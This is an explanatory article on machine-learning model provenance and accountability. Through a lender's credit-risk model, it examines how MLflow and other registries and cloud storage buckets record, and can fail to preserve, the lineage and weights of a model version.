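# Model provenance and versioning in machine learning registries

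## What model provenance is and what accountability needs from it

Model provenance is the record of how a trained machine-learning model was built and who handled it. It covers the model's data and code, the settings of the training run, any earlier model it started from, and its tests and approvals. Banks, hospitals and employers use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a scan or an interview. When someone disputes one of those decisions, an investigator has to trace it back to the model, and then to the people and choices behind the model.

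Suppose a lender scores loan applications with a model named credit-risk, and on 3 March it refuses an applicant because of her score. By the time she complains in September, the lender may have retrained the model several times under the same name, so the version its staff can open may not be the one that scored her. What she can find out depends on the records made in March or earlier, and on whether the files from that time still exist and match those records.

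### Weights, checkpoints, buckets and registries

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A lender's program might, for example, refuse anyone whose debts exceed half of their yearly income. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes training code. For a credit model, that code repeatedly predicts the outcomes of past loans, compares its predictions with the actual outcomes, and adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. A simple credit model may have a few dozen weights, while a large language model may have billions. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training code saves to disk during a run, which is one recorded execution of the code. A single run can produce many checkpoints.

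The model artefact is all the files needed to run the model: the weights, the configuration, the preprocessing code that turns an application form into numbers and, for language models, the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model takes as input. Preprocessing is easy to overlook. If credit-risk expects monthly income and someone later edits the preprocessing code to supply yearly income, the same weights will give the same applicant a very different score.

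Teams usually keep these files in a storage bucket, a container in a cloud object store where each file has a key such as "credit-risk/model.bin". The model registry is a separate database that names models, numbers their versions and stores facts about each version. Usage of the term varies. *Model Lakes* (2024) reserves "registry" for a store that adds version control to plain storage, while *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) applies the word to any central repository that stores, manages and distributes models. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) strictly separate the registry, which is software, from the checkpoint, which is an object the software handles. They are right to do so, because somebody can overwrite the file in the bucket without changing the registry entry.

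A digest helps to detect that. It is a short value that a hash function computes from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal characters for a file of any size, and any change to the file changes the value. If the lender logged the digest of its weights in March, its staff can check in September whether they have the same file. The digest does not show where the file came from, so a match is no evidence that the procedure in the notes produced the checkpoint. Retraining does not settle the matter either because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, training does not reproduce weights bit for bit.

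### Why a code commit does not identify a model

Programmers already have a good way of recording versions. Source control systems, of which Git is the most common, keep a history of a project's files, and each commit is a snapshot with its own identifier. For handwritten software, the commit comes close to fixing what the program does. The weights of a model depend on a good deal more:

*w* = *T*(*c*, *d*, *h*, *s*, *e*)

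*T* is the training process, *c* the code, *d* the data, *h* the settings (how large each adjustment is, how many passes over the data), *s* the random seed and *e* the environment of software libraries and hardware. A commit fixes *c*, and also *h* if the settings are stored in the code. If the lender uses the same commit to train on loans up to January and again on loans up to February, it gets two different models whose notes list the same commit.

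The lender could also commit the weights, since Git accepts any file. But much of Git's value lies in showing what changed between two versions, and that works for what Cesarano and Monperrus call symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a person can work out by reading them. Weights are trained artefacts, and comparing two sets of them reveals almost nothing about which applicants will now fail. Size is another obstacle. *The Pipeline for the Continuous Development of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a literature review with practitioner interviews, rules out Git as a model repository because frequent retraining demands too much storage. That is too sweeping for a small model, which credit-risk might be, but even then a commit that contains both code and weights shows only that someone saved them together.

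Teams may also discard models to save storage. Three of the practitioners in that review said they kept only key versions because they lacked resources or had no interest in the old ones.

Model registries developed unevenly to fill this gap. Contributors to the Caffe Model Zoo, an early community collection for the Caffe deep-learning framework, shared models through Dropbox or GitHub Gists, according to *DLHub* (2018). *ModelHub* (2016) brought Git-like commands (init, add, commit) to neural networks and stored settings, losses and accuracy figures with each version. Another early system, ModelDB, intercepted calls to two machine-learning libraries and logged the pipeline that led to each model. *Concept for a Technical Infrastructure for Management of Predictive Models* (Bachinger et al., 2021) reports that ModelDB did not store the model itself, the training data or the library version.

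The general idea of a model registry came from package registries, where programmers fetch shared code. The largest model registry, Hugging Face, has more than 600,000 models, according to *Model Lake* (2025). Package registries for programming languages have official version mechanisms, but in September 2024 Hugging Face had none for language models, and owners wrote version information into model names however they liked.

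### Provenance as a graph

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general vocabulary for provenance in *PROV-DM* (2013), and many machine-learning tools have since adopted it. The vocabulary has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a dataset. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions, and may be a person, an organisation or running software.

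With those types, the history of the model that scored the applicant in March fits into a small graph:

- The training run used the loan dataset and the training code.
- The training run generated the model.
- A data scientist was responsible for the training run.
- The approval used the model and its test results.
- A credit officer was responsible for the approval, and acted on behalf of the lender.

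W3C's names for provenance links, such as "wasGeneratedBy" and "actedOnBehalfOf", run backwards in time, so a reader starts at the model and traces its origins. The approval is recorded as a separate activity. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes two systems that work this way, AIPassport and SAO/RAInS. They connect data curation, the removal of personal identifiers, training and approval decisions in one structure that an auditor can query.

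Lineage is the part of the graph that links the model to its data, code, training run and parent models. The officer and her approval belong to provenance but not to lineage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction for data, in which lineage covers sources and transformations, and provenance adds ownership, custody and rights. The lender's lineage record would identify the past loans used to train credit-risk, while provenance would also cover whether the lender was entitled to train on them.

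A run can use one thing and generate another without the second being derived from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas. Likewise, a training run may open a test file to measure accuracy without that file influencing the weights. An investigator who wants to know whether certain records influenced the model therefore needs more than a list of the files the run opened.

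Provenance is difficult to state for anything that changes. W3C gives the example of a daily weather report, whose source data differ from one day to the next. It solves this by treating successive states as separate entities, so a car in Boston is one entity and the same car in Cambridge is another. By that logic, a registered model called "credit-risk" has no single provenance, but version 7 of it does, provided that "version 7" always refers to the same files.

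How much to record depends on how the record will be used. In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) list what to record for the data: its source, its collector, the rules for including or excluding records, and every cleaning step, with the person and date for each. For the model, they list weights, settings, source code, execution logs and environment. To test a record, they saved the datasets, cleaning steps and final formula of a simple linear regression, then followed the saved steps by hand in Microsoft Excel and arrived at the same formula. This is about as strong as provenance gets, and it works because a simple regression is a straight line. For the more complex classifier in their next experiment, they accepted that nobody could simulate its behaviour directly and used the record to help interpret it.

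Accountability also depends on where the provenance record is stored. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which further trained the DeepSeek-V4 language models, divided the work into five stages: two rounds of training, file conversion, deployment and evaluation. Each stage wrote a manifest next to its output and sent a copy to a central registry. Anyone who obtains the weights therefore also gets their history, even when the registry is offline.

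Many teams do far less. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, blame the extra work for developers, slower performance, and benefits that come late, if the developer sees them at all. In the lender's case, the team that trains the model in winter has to deal with the extra work and slowdown, while whoever handles a complaint in September benefits.

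### Four questions about one decision

Accountability is the ability to establish who must answer for a system's decision, and on what evidence. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) treats it as a relationship in which one party answers to another for certain outcomes. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in calling the party that must answer the "actor" and the party entitled to an explanation the "forum". Here the lender is the actor, and the forum includes the applicant and possibly a court or a regulator. The model is neither, since software cannot bear blame, and the lender does not meet its duty by pointing to a score.

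For the lender to answer her, its staff must be able to settle four questions:

1. Which model made this decision?
2. How was that model made?
3. What was it tested on?
4. Who approved it?

Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) argues that traceability requires showing how a system was created and for what purpose, as well as how it worked, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll drew requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the available tools, and found gaps between the two.

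Identifying the model requires a different kind of record from the rest. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between records from a system, such as logs of what it did, and records about it, such as training data, risk assessments and specifications. The log of 3 March is a record from the system, while the training notes, test results and approval are records about it. Someone has to link them through a shared identifier, which can be an exact version or, better, a digest. If the log holds only the name "credit-risk", the lender may have complete files on every version it trained and still be unable to tell which version applies to her.

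Knowing how a model was made can explain behaviour that its weights alone cannot. Kroll's 2020 chapter describes a case in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the models rated patients with asthma as lower risk, although doctors knew their risk was higher. The models had learned this from the training data because the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did better. An investigator with only the weights could have found the pattern, but would have needed the history of the data to explain it.

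Test records provide a standard for judging the model. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss any single wrong diagnosis as part of the expected 6%, and a general decline in accuracy as a "bug". Without a record of the test data and the result, nobody outside the team can contradict them. Even with a good record, Kroll observes, tests may establish that a credit score ranks borrowers correctly by risk but leave open whether loan officers use the score properly or whether the lending as a whole discriminates unduly.

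It can be hard to establish who approved a model because of what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996 as the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system that does harm, she wrote, "it may not be obvious who is to blame". She found the problem at four levels: companies in which no one is responsible for every development decision, teams that each write some parts and borrow others, systems that depend on other systems, and hardware that fails in ways hard to tell from software faults. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem worse, because developers build on pre-trained models that many other people helped make. At the lender, one person chose the past loans, another trained the model, a third put it into service, and a committee may have set the score below which applicants fail, which may not be in the model artefact.

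Finding the cause of a failure does not by itself establish who is responsible for it. Kroll's example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch in June 1996 at a direct cost of about $370 million. The inquiry traced the failure to a routine, carried over from Ariane 4, that the rocket needed only on the ground. Programmers, requirements engineers, testers and managers could each have caught the fault, but each attended to their own part. No individual or team was held directly responsible, though the European Space Agency took responsibility for the loss as an organisation. Naming an approver is a partial remedy because it settles in advance whose job it is to review the whole system.

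Provenance provides only part of what accountability needs. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) distinguishes tracing how things relate from judging whether an action was justified. The lender's graph can show that the credit officer approved version 7 on a given day with the test results attached. The forum has to decide whether she read them and whether she should have refused.

All of this assumes that the records are sound. Kroll requires that they be faithful to what happened, that they stay intact from their creation until the review, and that the reviewer and anyone who relies on the reviewer can tell that they meet both conditions. The lender keeps its own records during the six months between the refusal and the complaint, and it has the most to lose from them. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, recruited online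 from 21 countries. Eighty-seven per cent said their organisations recorded information about these systems automatically, and 16% had found problems such as missing details or contradictions, which excludes any problems that went unnoticed. One respondent described colleagues who altered records in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit.

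## How MLflow records where a model came from

Suppose the lender keeps its records in MLflow, an open-source program that began at the software company Databricks. Data scientists use it to record their training runs and number the resulting models. According to the registry documentation, each registered version links to the run, logged model or notebook that produced it, "enabling full reproducibility". If that is true of version 7 of credit-risk, the lender can show the applicant exactly how it made the model that refused her. Whether it is true depends on what MLflow records at each step and what it leaves to the data scientist.

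### From a training run to version 7

MLflow uses two stores. The backend store is a database of names, settings, results and other metadata, while the artefact store holds files. In one setup from MLflow's tracking documentation, the database runs on Postgres and the files go to a bucket on Amazon's S3 storage service. With that setup, the lender's model would become version 7 in six steps:

1. The data scientist starts a run. MLflow adds an entry to the database with a run ID, the start time and the name of the script. Sometimes it also adds the Git commit.
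2. Her code logs parameters, such as the number of passes over the data. Each parameter is a pair of text strings in the database, and she chooses both.
3. The code logs metrics, such as accuracy on past loans. Metrics must be numbers, and the database keeps the full history of each one, so she can watch the error fall during training.
4. The code logs the dataset. The database receives a name, a digest, a source, the column names and types, and summary figures such as the row count. The loan records stay where they are.
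5. The code logs the model. The weights go to the bucket, along with small text files that list the Python packages a user needs to load them. In MLflow 3, the model also gets a database record with an ID of its own.
6. The data scientist registers the model as credit-risk. The first model under a name becomes version 1 and each later one adds 1, so hers becomes version 7. The database gains a version record, and the files in the bucket stay put.

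A blogger who writes as claudia explains that the last step moves no files because a registered model is only a named "pointer" to existing files.

The MLflow server does not have to handle the files. In the S3 setup, the data scientist's program gets an address from the server and uploads the weights directly to the bucket, so she needs permission to write there. A team can instead route uploads through the server so that its members do not need credentials for the bucket. But MLflow's developers warn that anyone who can log in to such a server can access every file that the server can.

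MLflow cannot check most of what it receives. If the code logs a tree depth of 4 but trains with a depth of 6, the database will show 4. MLflow's automatic logging, available for several common libraries, reduces this risk because it reads the settings from the model object.

The contents of the bucket also depend on what the data scientist logs. Version 7 includes the preprocessing code only if she bundles it with the weights into one object before logging. Otherwise, version 7 contains only part of the model artefact, and an investigator has to find the preprocessing script elsewhere.

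A run can also change after training ends. Anyone with write access can resume it by its ID and log more parameters and metrics. In an older release of the source code, MLflow clears a resumed run's end time but keeps its original source version. If the data scientist edits her code in April and resumes a run from February, the new values will appear beside February's commit.

### What MLflow 3 changed

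Before MLflow 3, a model was one of a run's output files. This worked well when each run trained one model and nobody tested it again. But a run could save 20 checkpoints, and a validation team might later test one of them on newer loans in a separate run. The test results and the weights then belonged to different runs, and someone had to remember which checkpoint the results came from.

MLflow 3 gives each logged model its own record. In the release announcement, MLflow's maintainers describe this as a move beyond the "run-centric approach" and say it helps organise deep-learning checkpoints, among other things. Parameters, metrics and traces can be attached to the logged model's ID. A trace logs one request to an application and the steps the software took to answer it.

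The lender can therefore see February's training results and March's validation results together. According to Databricks' *Model Registry improvements with MLflow 3*, the company's hosted registry shows all the metrics and parameters of a registered version's logged model on one page, whichever experiment they came from. The page also shows traces from both development and live use. If the lender had tracing switched on when it refused the applicant, the trace could link her application to a particular model ID, which would answer the first of the four questions.

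Databricks' *Track versions of Git-based applications with MLflow* describes an environment variable, a setting outside the program's code, where operators put the active model's ID. If an operator deploys a new model but forgets to change the variable, MLflow will attach the new model's traces to the old one.

Because MLflow separates models from runs, a model record can also exist without a run or any files. MLflow has a function that creates an "external model" record for a model kept elsewhere. In one example, the user types in a chatbot's version tag and temperature setting by hand. These records are useful for keeping an inventory, but as provenance they are only a signed-in user's description of a model that MLflow has never stored.

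### The fields of a model version

When the data scientist registers credit-risk, MLflow creates a record of the type ModelVersion. MLflow's *Class ModelRegistry.ModelVersion*, a reference page for programmers, lists 18 fields:

| Field | Content for version 7 |
|---|---|
| name, version | "credit-risk" and 7 |
| source | address of the model files at the time of registration |
| run_id | ID of the training run, if MLflow recorded one |
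| run_link | link to the run, if it is on a different server from the registry |
| model_id | ID of the logged model |
| user_id | user who created the version |
| creation_timestamp, last_updated_timestamp | when the user created the version, and when someone last changed its metadata |
| status, status_message | current status of the version, with details if it is pending or has failed |
| current_stage | stage label, such as "Staging" or "Production" |
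| aliases | movable labels, such as "champion" |
| tags | any pairs of keys and values |
| description | free text |
| model_params, model_metrics | settings and test results |
| deployment_job_state | progress of an automated deployment job |

The record has no field for a digest of the model files. The source field holds an address, so if someone overwrites the weights there, the record doesn't change. Even the time of the last update stays the same, because it covers only metadata. An investigator who follows the address in September can't tell from the record whether the file she finds is the one that was there in February. The lender could compute a digest and store it in a tag, which would reveal an accidental change to the files. But anyone who can edit the tags could also replace the digest, so some teams sign their models.

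The record also contains little information about the people responsible for a model. The user_id identifies whoever registered the version, who may not have trained or approved it, and in many companies it will be the account of an automated job. For approvals, MLflow's documentation suggests a tag such as "validation_status:approved". This tag holds only a key and a value, so it doesn't record the credit officer's name, the date or the test results she relied on. The lender can add more tags for those, but the registry doesn't require them.

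MLflow does not require lineage either. The run_id applies only if the files came from a run on an MLflow server, and the model_id is optional. Databricks' *Create Model Version*, the API reference for creating the record, marks both the source and the run_id as optional. A colleague could therefore upload weights from a laptop and register them as version 8 of credit-risk, with no link to any run. This seems to conflict with the statement that each version links to whatever produced it.

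A version number identifies a model only if it is never reused. *MLFlow important notes*, by mkhassan, describes a user who deletes version 3 and then registers another model, which becomes version 4 rather than reusing the number 3. These are one user's notes, and they cover only the deletion of a single version. A team can also delete a registered model with all its versions. A lender that deleted credit-risk and created it again could eventually have a second version 7, since the first model under a new name becomes version 1. Its decision logs should therefore include the model ID or a digest as well as the version number.

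### What the dataset digest covers

To reproduce version 7 in full, the lender would need every input to its training, starting with the data. For data, MLflow offers a digest, which MLflow's documentation calls a "Unique hash/fingerprint". The source code shows that the digest often covers much less than the dataset:

- For a dataset in the format of Hugging Face's data library, MLflow hashes the first 10,000 rows. If the lender has a million past loans, the other 990,000 have no effect on the digest.
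- For a table in Spark, a system that spreads large datasets over many machines, MLflow hashes the query plan, which is the list of operations that produces the table. The developers note in the code that this is much more efficient than hashing the records. But if someone corrects 5,000 loan outcomes and the data scientist repeats the same query, the digest can stay the same.
- For test data in MLflow's evaluation function, MLflow computes a hash from the number of rows, the first five rows, the last five and the column names. Someone could alter 19,990 of the 20,000 loans in a test set without changing it.

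According to a comment in the evaluation code, the hash covers 20 rows at each end, but the code uses five. When a table cell contains a list or dictionary, such as a chat transcript, the function that should hash it always returns an empty value, so changes to the list or dictionary don't affect the hash.

The digest is also short. In a sample output from MLflow's documentation, a table of 4,898 wines has the digest 2a1e42c4. Eight hexadecimal characters allow 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, values, so a chance match is unlikely. Among 300 datasets there are 44,850 pairs, and the probability that any two share a digest is about 1 in 96,000. However, a forger could use a computer to try billions of small changes to a dataset until one gives the right digest. With the Hugging Face format, the forger could skip this search by changing only rows after the first 10,000.

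Other parts of the dataset record partly make up for this. The row count changes if someone adds loans, but not if someone edits existing ones. For Spark tables, MLflow allows five seconds for an approximate count and writes "unknown" if it gets no usable figure. Users can also supply their own digest, which MLflow stores as given, so a careful team can compute one from all of its data.

Delta tables are a better safeguard for teams that use Spark. Delta is a storage format that numbers each version of a table, and MLflow can store that number with the dataset. The lender can then return to the exact loans if it has kept that version. The data scientist should give the version number herself, because if she logs a table she has already loaded and leaves the number out, MLflow looks up the latest version at that moment, which may be newer than the one she trained on. If she describes the data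 with an SQL query instead, MLflow does not accept a version number.

The source field for a dataset likewise records what the user states. The developers write that the path or table name need not match the data exactly, because the user may have modified the data after loading it. If the data scientist removes all self-employed borrowers before training, the source will still be the full loan table. If she gives no source for data in pandas, a popular Python library for smaller tables, MLflow records the location of the code instead, so the record may identify a notebook rather than any data.

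A user may forget to log the dataset. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* gives an example that trains a model on measurements of iris flowers and then logs the table in a separate line of code. The model would train just as well without that line, but it would have no link to the table. The line also does not prove that the model learned from that table, because the training library and the logging function do not exchange information.

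### Code, settings and environment

MLflow records which code produced a model mainly by its Git commit. According to older MLflow documentation, it records the commit only for runs started from an MLflow Project, a folder of code in a standard layout. For traces, Databricks says MLflow detects the commit whenever the program runs from a Git repository, though users can override the value.

MLflow may not record the commit, depending on how a run is created. Packt's textbook chapter *Tracking notebook and pipeline versioning* warns that runs from Jupyter notebooks, where many data scientists do their early work, may not show the exact commit. In a GitHub post, *No Default logging of system tags*, ElisonSherton reported that runs created through MLflow's lower-level programming interface lacked the usual automatic tags, even though the code was in a Git repository. A single report that nobody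 answered is weak evidence, but the lender can easily check its own runs for the same gap.

Recording the wrong commit can do more harm than recording none. If the data scientist changes how the preprocessing code treats missing incomes, trains the model and only later commits the change, the run will record the hash of the previous commit. An investigator who checks out that commit will study code that did not produce version 7.

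MLflow 3.4 introduced an experimental feature that records the code version behind language-model applications and agents. After the user calls a particular function, MLflow records the Git branch, the commit and whether the folder has uncommitted changes, and saves those changes as a diff, a list of the lines that differ. An ordinary Git diff omits new files that nobody has added to the repository, so a new preprocessing script could still go unrecorded. A data scientist training a credit model for a lender might also overlook the feature, because it is in the language-model part of the documentation.

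Settings are easier to capture, especially with automatic logging, but the random seed is often missing from the record because nobody sets one. MLflow's example of automatic logging randomly splits a diabetes dataset into training and test data, then trains a random forest, a model made of many randomised decision trees. The example fixes three of the forest's settings but sets no seed for either step, so running it twice will produce a different split and a different forest, even with the same code, data and packages.

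The environment files list the Python version and packages needed to load the model and obtain predictions, not everything needed to reproduce its training, so they may omit a package that the lender used only to clean its data. They do not normally describe the operating system, the graphics card or its driver, any of which can alter the arithmetic slightly. The packages matter for old models because Python's pickle format, a common way to save a scikit-learn model, stores the model's numbers and the names of the code it needs but not the code itself, so the same file can fail or behave differently under a later release of scikit-learn.

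"Full reproducibility" therefore overstates what MLflow provides. If a data scientist uses a numbered table, commits her code first, fixes the seed and logs everything, a colleague could use the record to train a very similar model. MLflow helps her do this but requires none of it, and even if she does it all, the weights may not match bit for bit. If the applicant's score was just below the cut-off, a retrained model might have passed her, which would not explain why the original refused her. She needs the original files, and although MLflow's record can be used to find them, it can't be used to verify them.

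### How other registries treat files, edits and lineage

Some other registries control the files more tightly. Databricks offers a hosted edition of MLflow's registry inside Unity Catalog, its system for controlling access to a company's data. GitLab's *Model registry* describes the software-development platform's registry, which also accepts commands from MLflow's client program.

| Registry | Model files | Changes to an existing version | Compulsory lineage |
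|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow, open source | points to them | users can edit the description, tags and aliases; the files can change at their address | none |
| Unity Catalog | stores them | users can edit the comment, tags and aliases | none, but a model signature is compulsory |
| GitLab | stores them | users can add and delete files | none, but a version number is compulsory |

In Unity Catalog, version 7 has its own copy of the files, so it would survive if someone overwrote the data scientist's original folder. The update call in Databricks' *Model Versions* accepts only a new comment, although other calls change tags and aliases. According to Databricks' *w.model_versions*, each version also has a unique ID, which would distinguish two versions with the same name and number.

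Unity Catalog gives less protection against deletion than open-source MLflow. mkhassan notes that when a user deletes something in open-source MLflow, the program generally changes its status and leaves the data in place. Databricks warns that deleting a model in Unity Catalog permanently removes its metadata and the files that the catalogue stores. According to Databricks' *Delete Model Version*, only the model's owner and administrators can delete a single version. At the lender, the owner may well be the team whose model is under investigation. Amazon's SageMaker also lets users delete a version from its console, as AWS's *Delete a Model Version* describes.

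Unity Catalog requires only a model signature, which is a description of the model's inputs and outputs, not a cryptographic signature. For a credit-risk model, it might list "income" as a number but would not specify whether that means monthly or yearly income. Links to the training run and the dataset are optional.

Many companies keep a staging environment for tests and a production environment for live decisions. Databricks recommends moving the training code from staging to production and training the model again there. It suggests copying the finished model only where retraining is too expensive. Retraining under controlled conditions gives a clearer record of how the live model was made. But it also produces a different model from the one that passed the tests in staging, so the lender has to test the new model before it can report version 7's results. A copied model keeps its weights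 but becomes a new version under another name, so the lender has to record that the two versions are the same model.

GitLab stores the files that users upload but lets them change the contents afterwards. Anyone with at least the Reporter permission level can modify a version, and GitLab documents how to delete individual files from it. Version 1.4.2 could contain one set of weights in March and another in September. The registry's strength is its link to the development process. If an automated GitLab job creates the version, the team can attach the job's logs and the merge request, in which colleagues discuss and approve a change to the code. The merge request is better evidence of approval than a tag, at least for the code, but linking it is optional.

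GitLab also requires semantic version numbers, which have major, minor and patch parts. A major change breaks the applications that use the model, a minor one adds a feature, and a patch requires no action. GitLab gives a daily retrain as an example of a patch and describes automatic updates to a new patch as safe. These updates are safe for the lender's software, which will keep running, but an applicant near the cut-off might fail under 1.4.2 and pass under 1.4.3.

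The data platform Snowflake is stricter about changing files. Users can modify some properties of a version, but according to Snowflake's *ALTER MODEL … ADD VERSION*, the model implementation inside it is immutable, so new weights need a new entry. Most people would probably expect this from the word "version".

### Preprocessing and feature selection

Even a registry with immutable files may lack a record of the decisions that shaped the data. Vonderhaar and colleagues reviewed MLflow and four similar tools (Data Version Control, Weights & Biases, Neptune AI and Comet) and concluded that they track datasets, model versions and settings, but were not built to record details such as preprocessing steps or feature selection. Feature selection is the choice of which facts about an applicant the model may use. If the lender's team dropped postcode because it stood in for ethnicity, or kept it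 anyway, a regulator would want to know who decided and when.

For their own experiments they used yProv4ML, a Python library that writes provenance in the W3C's vocabulary. Their record for the linear regression has separate entries for removing empty rows and for standardising the values. MLflow could hold the same information, since it accepts files in any format and parameters of any name. But MLflow has no standard place for this information, so two teams at the lender might record the same step differently, or one might leave it out. yProv4ML has a similar weakness, because it also depends on calls that the developer has to write.

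Porto, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) write in *Gypscie* that many systems for managing AI artefacts specialise in certain stages of a model's life, certain kinds of artefact or certain computing platforms, so nobody gets a complete view. Their system, Gypscie, treats a preprocessing pipeline as an artefact, just like a dataset or a model. It stores the pipeline as a graph of operations and gives each artefact an identifier that does not depend on which machine holds it.

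The main example is a project that forecasts rain in Rio de Janeiro up to six hours ahead. Its engineers build the training data from historical weather records, keeping only the days on which rainfall exceeded a threshold. A forecaster who knew only that the model was trained on the city's weather records would not know that dry days had been left out, which could matter when the model predicts a storm. Meteorologists on the project check forecasts of extreme rain against other observations, and they may also consult the record of how the model was produced.

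Porto and colleagues compare Gypscie with other systems and find that it covers more of the life cycle, but they designed both the system and the comparison. Gypscie also leaves users to decide whether one artefact counts as a new version of another, so a team at the lender that changed both the data and the algorithm could still register the result as the next version of credit-risk.

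## What happens to model files in a storage bucket

MLflow's record of version 7 contains an address for the weights but no digest of them, so it describes the right model only while the same file stays at that address. The registry can't ensure this because the file sits in a storage bucket with its own settings and write permissions.

### Overwriting and deleting in Amazon S3

A program changes a file in Amazon S3 by writing a complete new file to the same key. The new file permanently replaces the old one unless object versioning, a bucket setting that keeps earlier copies, is on. The setting is off by default, according to AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning*.

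With versioning on, S3 gives every new file a version ID that users can't edit. When a program writes to an existing key, the earlier file stays in the bucket under its own ID and becomes "noncurrent". According to AWS's *How S3 Versioning works*, a request with only the key returns the newest file, while one that also includes an old version ID returns that version.

Versioning makes an ordinary delete reversible too. S3 adds a delete marker, an empty entry that hides the file. Anyone who requests the key gets a "404 Not Found" error, but the earlier copies are still in the bucket. To remove a copy permanently, someone with permission must send a delete request that includes its version ID. The bucket's owner can require a second form of authentication for such requests.

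A team that has turned versioning on can't turn it off again, only suspend it, perhaps to stop old copies from piling up. Existing copies stay, but new files get the version ID "null", and a key can have only one null version at a time. A second write to the same key during the suspension therefore destroys the first, as AWS's *Adding objects to versioning-suspended buckets* shows. An ordinary delete also removes the null version but not copies with other IDs, according to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*.

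| Versioning | Write to an existing key | Delete without a version ID |
|---|---|---|
| Off | replaces the old file for good | removes the file for good |
| On | adds a version and keeps all earlier ones | adds a delete marker and keeps all earlier versions |
| Suspended | adds a null version, which replaces any earlier null version | removes any null version and adds a delete marker |

Files saved before versioning was turned on also have the ID null, so a write to the same key after versioning is suspended can unexpectedly destroy them. Suppose the lender saved version 7's weights in February, turned versioning on at the start of March, saved retrained weights to the same key later that month, and suspended versioning in April. The next write to that key would destroy the February weights, because the new file would also have the ID null. The March weights would survive because they have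 their own ID.

### How version 7 lost its weights

Now suppose that the lender never turned versioning on, and that its scripts always save the model under the key "credit-risk/model.bin".

1. 20 February: The data scientist trains a model, writes the weights to the key and registers that address as version 7. The credit officer approves version 7 because of its test scores.
2. 3 March: The scoring service, which has loaded version 7, scores the applicant, and the lender refuses her.
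3. 10 March: A scheduled job retrains the model on newer loans and writes the new weights to the same key. S3 replaces the February file. The job doesn't register a new version.
4. 11 March: The scoring service restarts and loads version 7 again. It gets the March weights, but its log still lists version 7.
5. September: The applicant complains. Staff open version 7 in the registry and find the February run, the February test scores and the approval. When they load the model, they get the March weights.

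The registry shows no sign of a problem, because the entry for version 7 looks exactly as it did before 10 March.

The weights that scored the applicant no longer exist, so if staff run her application through version 7 again, they are testing it against a different model. If she passes, they may conclude that the refusal was a mistake in the scoring service, and if she fails, they may tell her that they have confirmed the result, but they have no basis for either conclusion.

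The scores of everyone who applied after the restart came from weights that nobody tested or approved, although the lender's records link each score to the credit officer's approval of version 7. If the lender runs the scoring service on several machines and only some of them restarted, different models may have scored two people who applied at the same moment.

Versioning in the bucket would have saved the February weights, but it wouldn't have prevented the mix-up. A request for version 7's address returns the newest copy, so the scoring service would still have loaded the March weights on 11 March. In September, staff could have listed the copies in the bucket and picked the one that was current on 3 March, but only if someone had suspected an overwrite.

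They would also have to do this for each file, because S3 versions each key separately. If the job replaced both the weights and the preprocessing code on 10 March, restoring only the February weights would pair them with the newer preprocessing code, a combination that was never used to score anyone.

### How MLflow's default paths help

A lender that lets MLflow choose all the paths will probably never overwrite a registered model by accident. By default, MLflow gives each run a separate folder. MLflow's *Command-Line Interface* gives the folder's path as the experiment's artefact location, then the run ID, then "artifacts". Every new run has a new ID, so a retraining job that starts a run and logs its model through MLflow writes to a new folder and leaves version 7's files unchanged.

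Several common practices bring the risk back:

- **Fixed keys.** A scoring service may expect to find its model at one unchanging address, so a deployment script copies the newest weights to a key such as "credit-risk/latest/model.bin". This is harmless until someone registers that address as a version.
- **Direct writes.** In the S3 setup described earlier, data scientists upload straight to the bucket. A script with the same credentials can replace a file in any run's folder without contacting the MLflow server.
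- **Sources from outside.** Whoever creates a version can supply the address of its files. harupy, in *Disallow using a file URI as model version source*, changed MLflow to refuse addresses on a local disk by default, since they could give access to arbitrary files there. That closes a security hole, but someone can still register a bucket address and change the file afterwards.
- **Resumed runs.** A resumed run keeps its ID and therefore its folder. If the data scientist resumes the February run and logs another file under the same name, it can replace the original.

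MLflow's *Artifact Stores* warns that if nobody configures a storage location, such as a bucket, MLflow saves the files on the hard drive of the computer that executes the run. The registry may then list a version whose only copy is on a data scientist's laptop. A colleague who follows the path on another computer will find nothing, or possibly a different file.

### How Google Cloud and Azure differ

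On Google Cloud, the lender would have had until 17 March to notice the overwrite and restore the February weights. Google Cloud's *Soft delete* describes a feature that keeps deleted and overwritten files for seven days and is on by default in new buckets. Staff can list these files but must restore them before reading them. A team can extend the period to at most 90 days, which would have lasted until 8 June, about three months before the complaint.

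Google Cloud also has object versioning, which teams must turn on. It keeps old copies until someone removes them. Google Cloud's *Object Versioning* recommends soft delete instead for protection against accidental or malicious deletion. This is reasonable for deleted files, since a missing file usually causes an error soon after it disappears. But when a model file is overwritten, the new model still produces scores, so nobody may look for the old one until a customer complains months later.

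Even with versioning off, Google's system gives every file a generation number and gives any replacement a new one. If the lender had stored the file's number in a tag on version 7, staff could have compared it with the current number in September and seen that someone had replaced the file. They would then have known not to rely on the score it produced.

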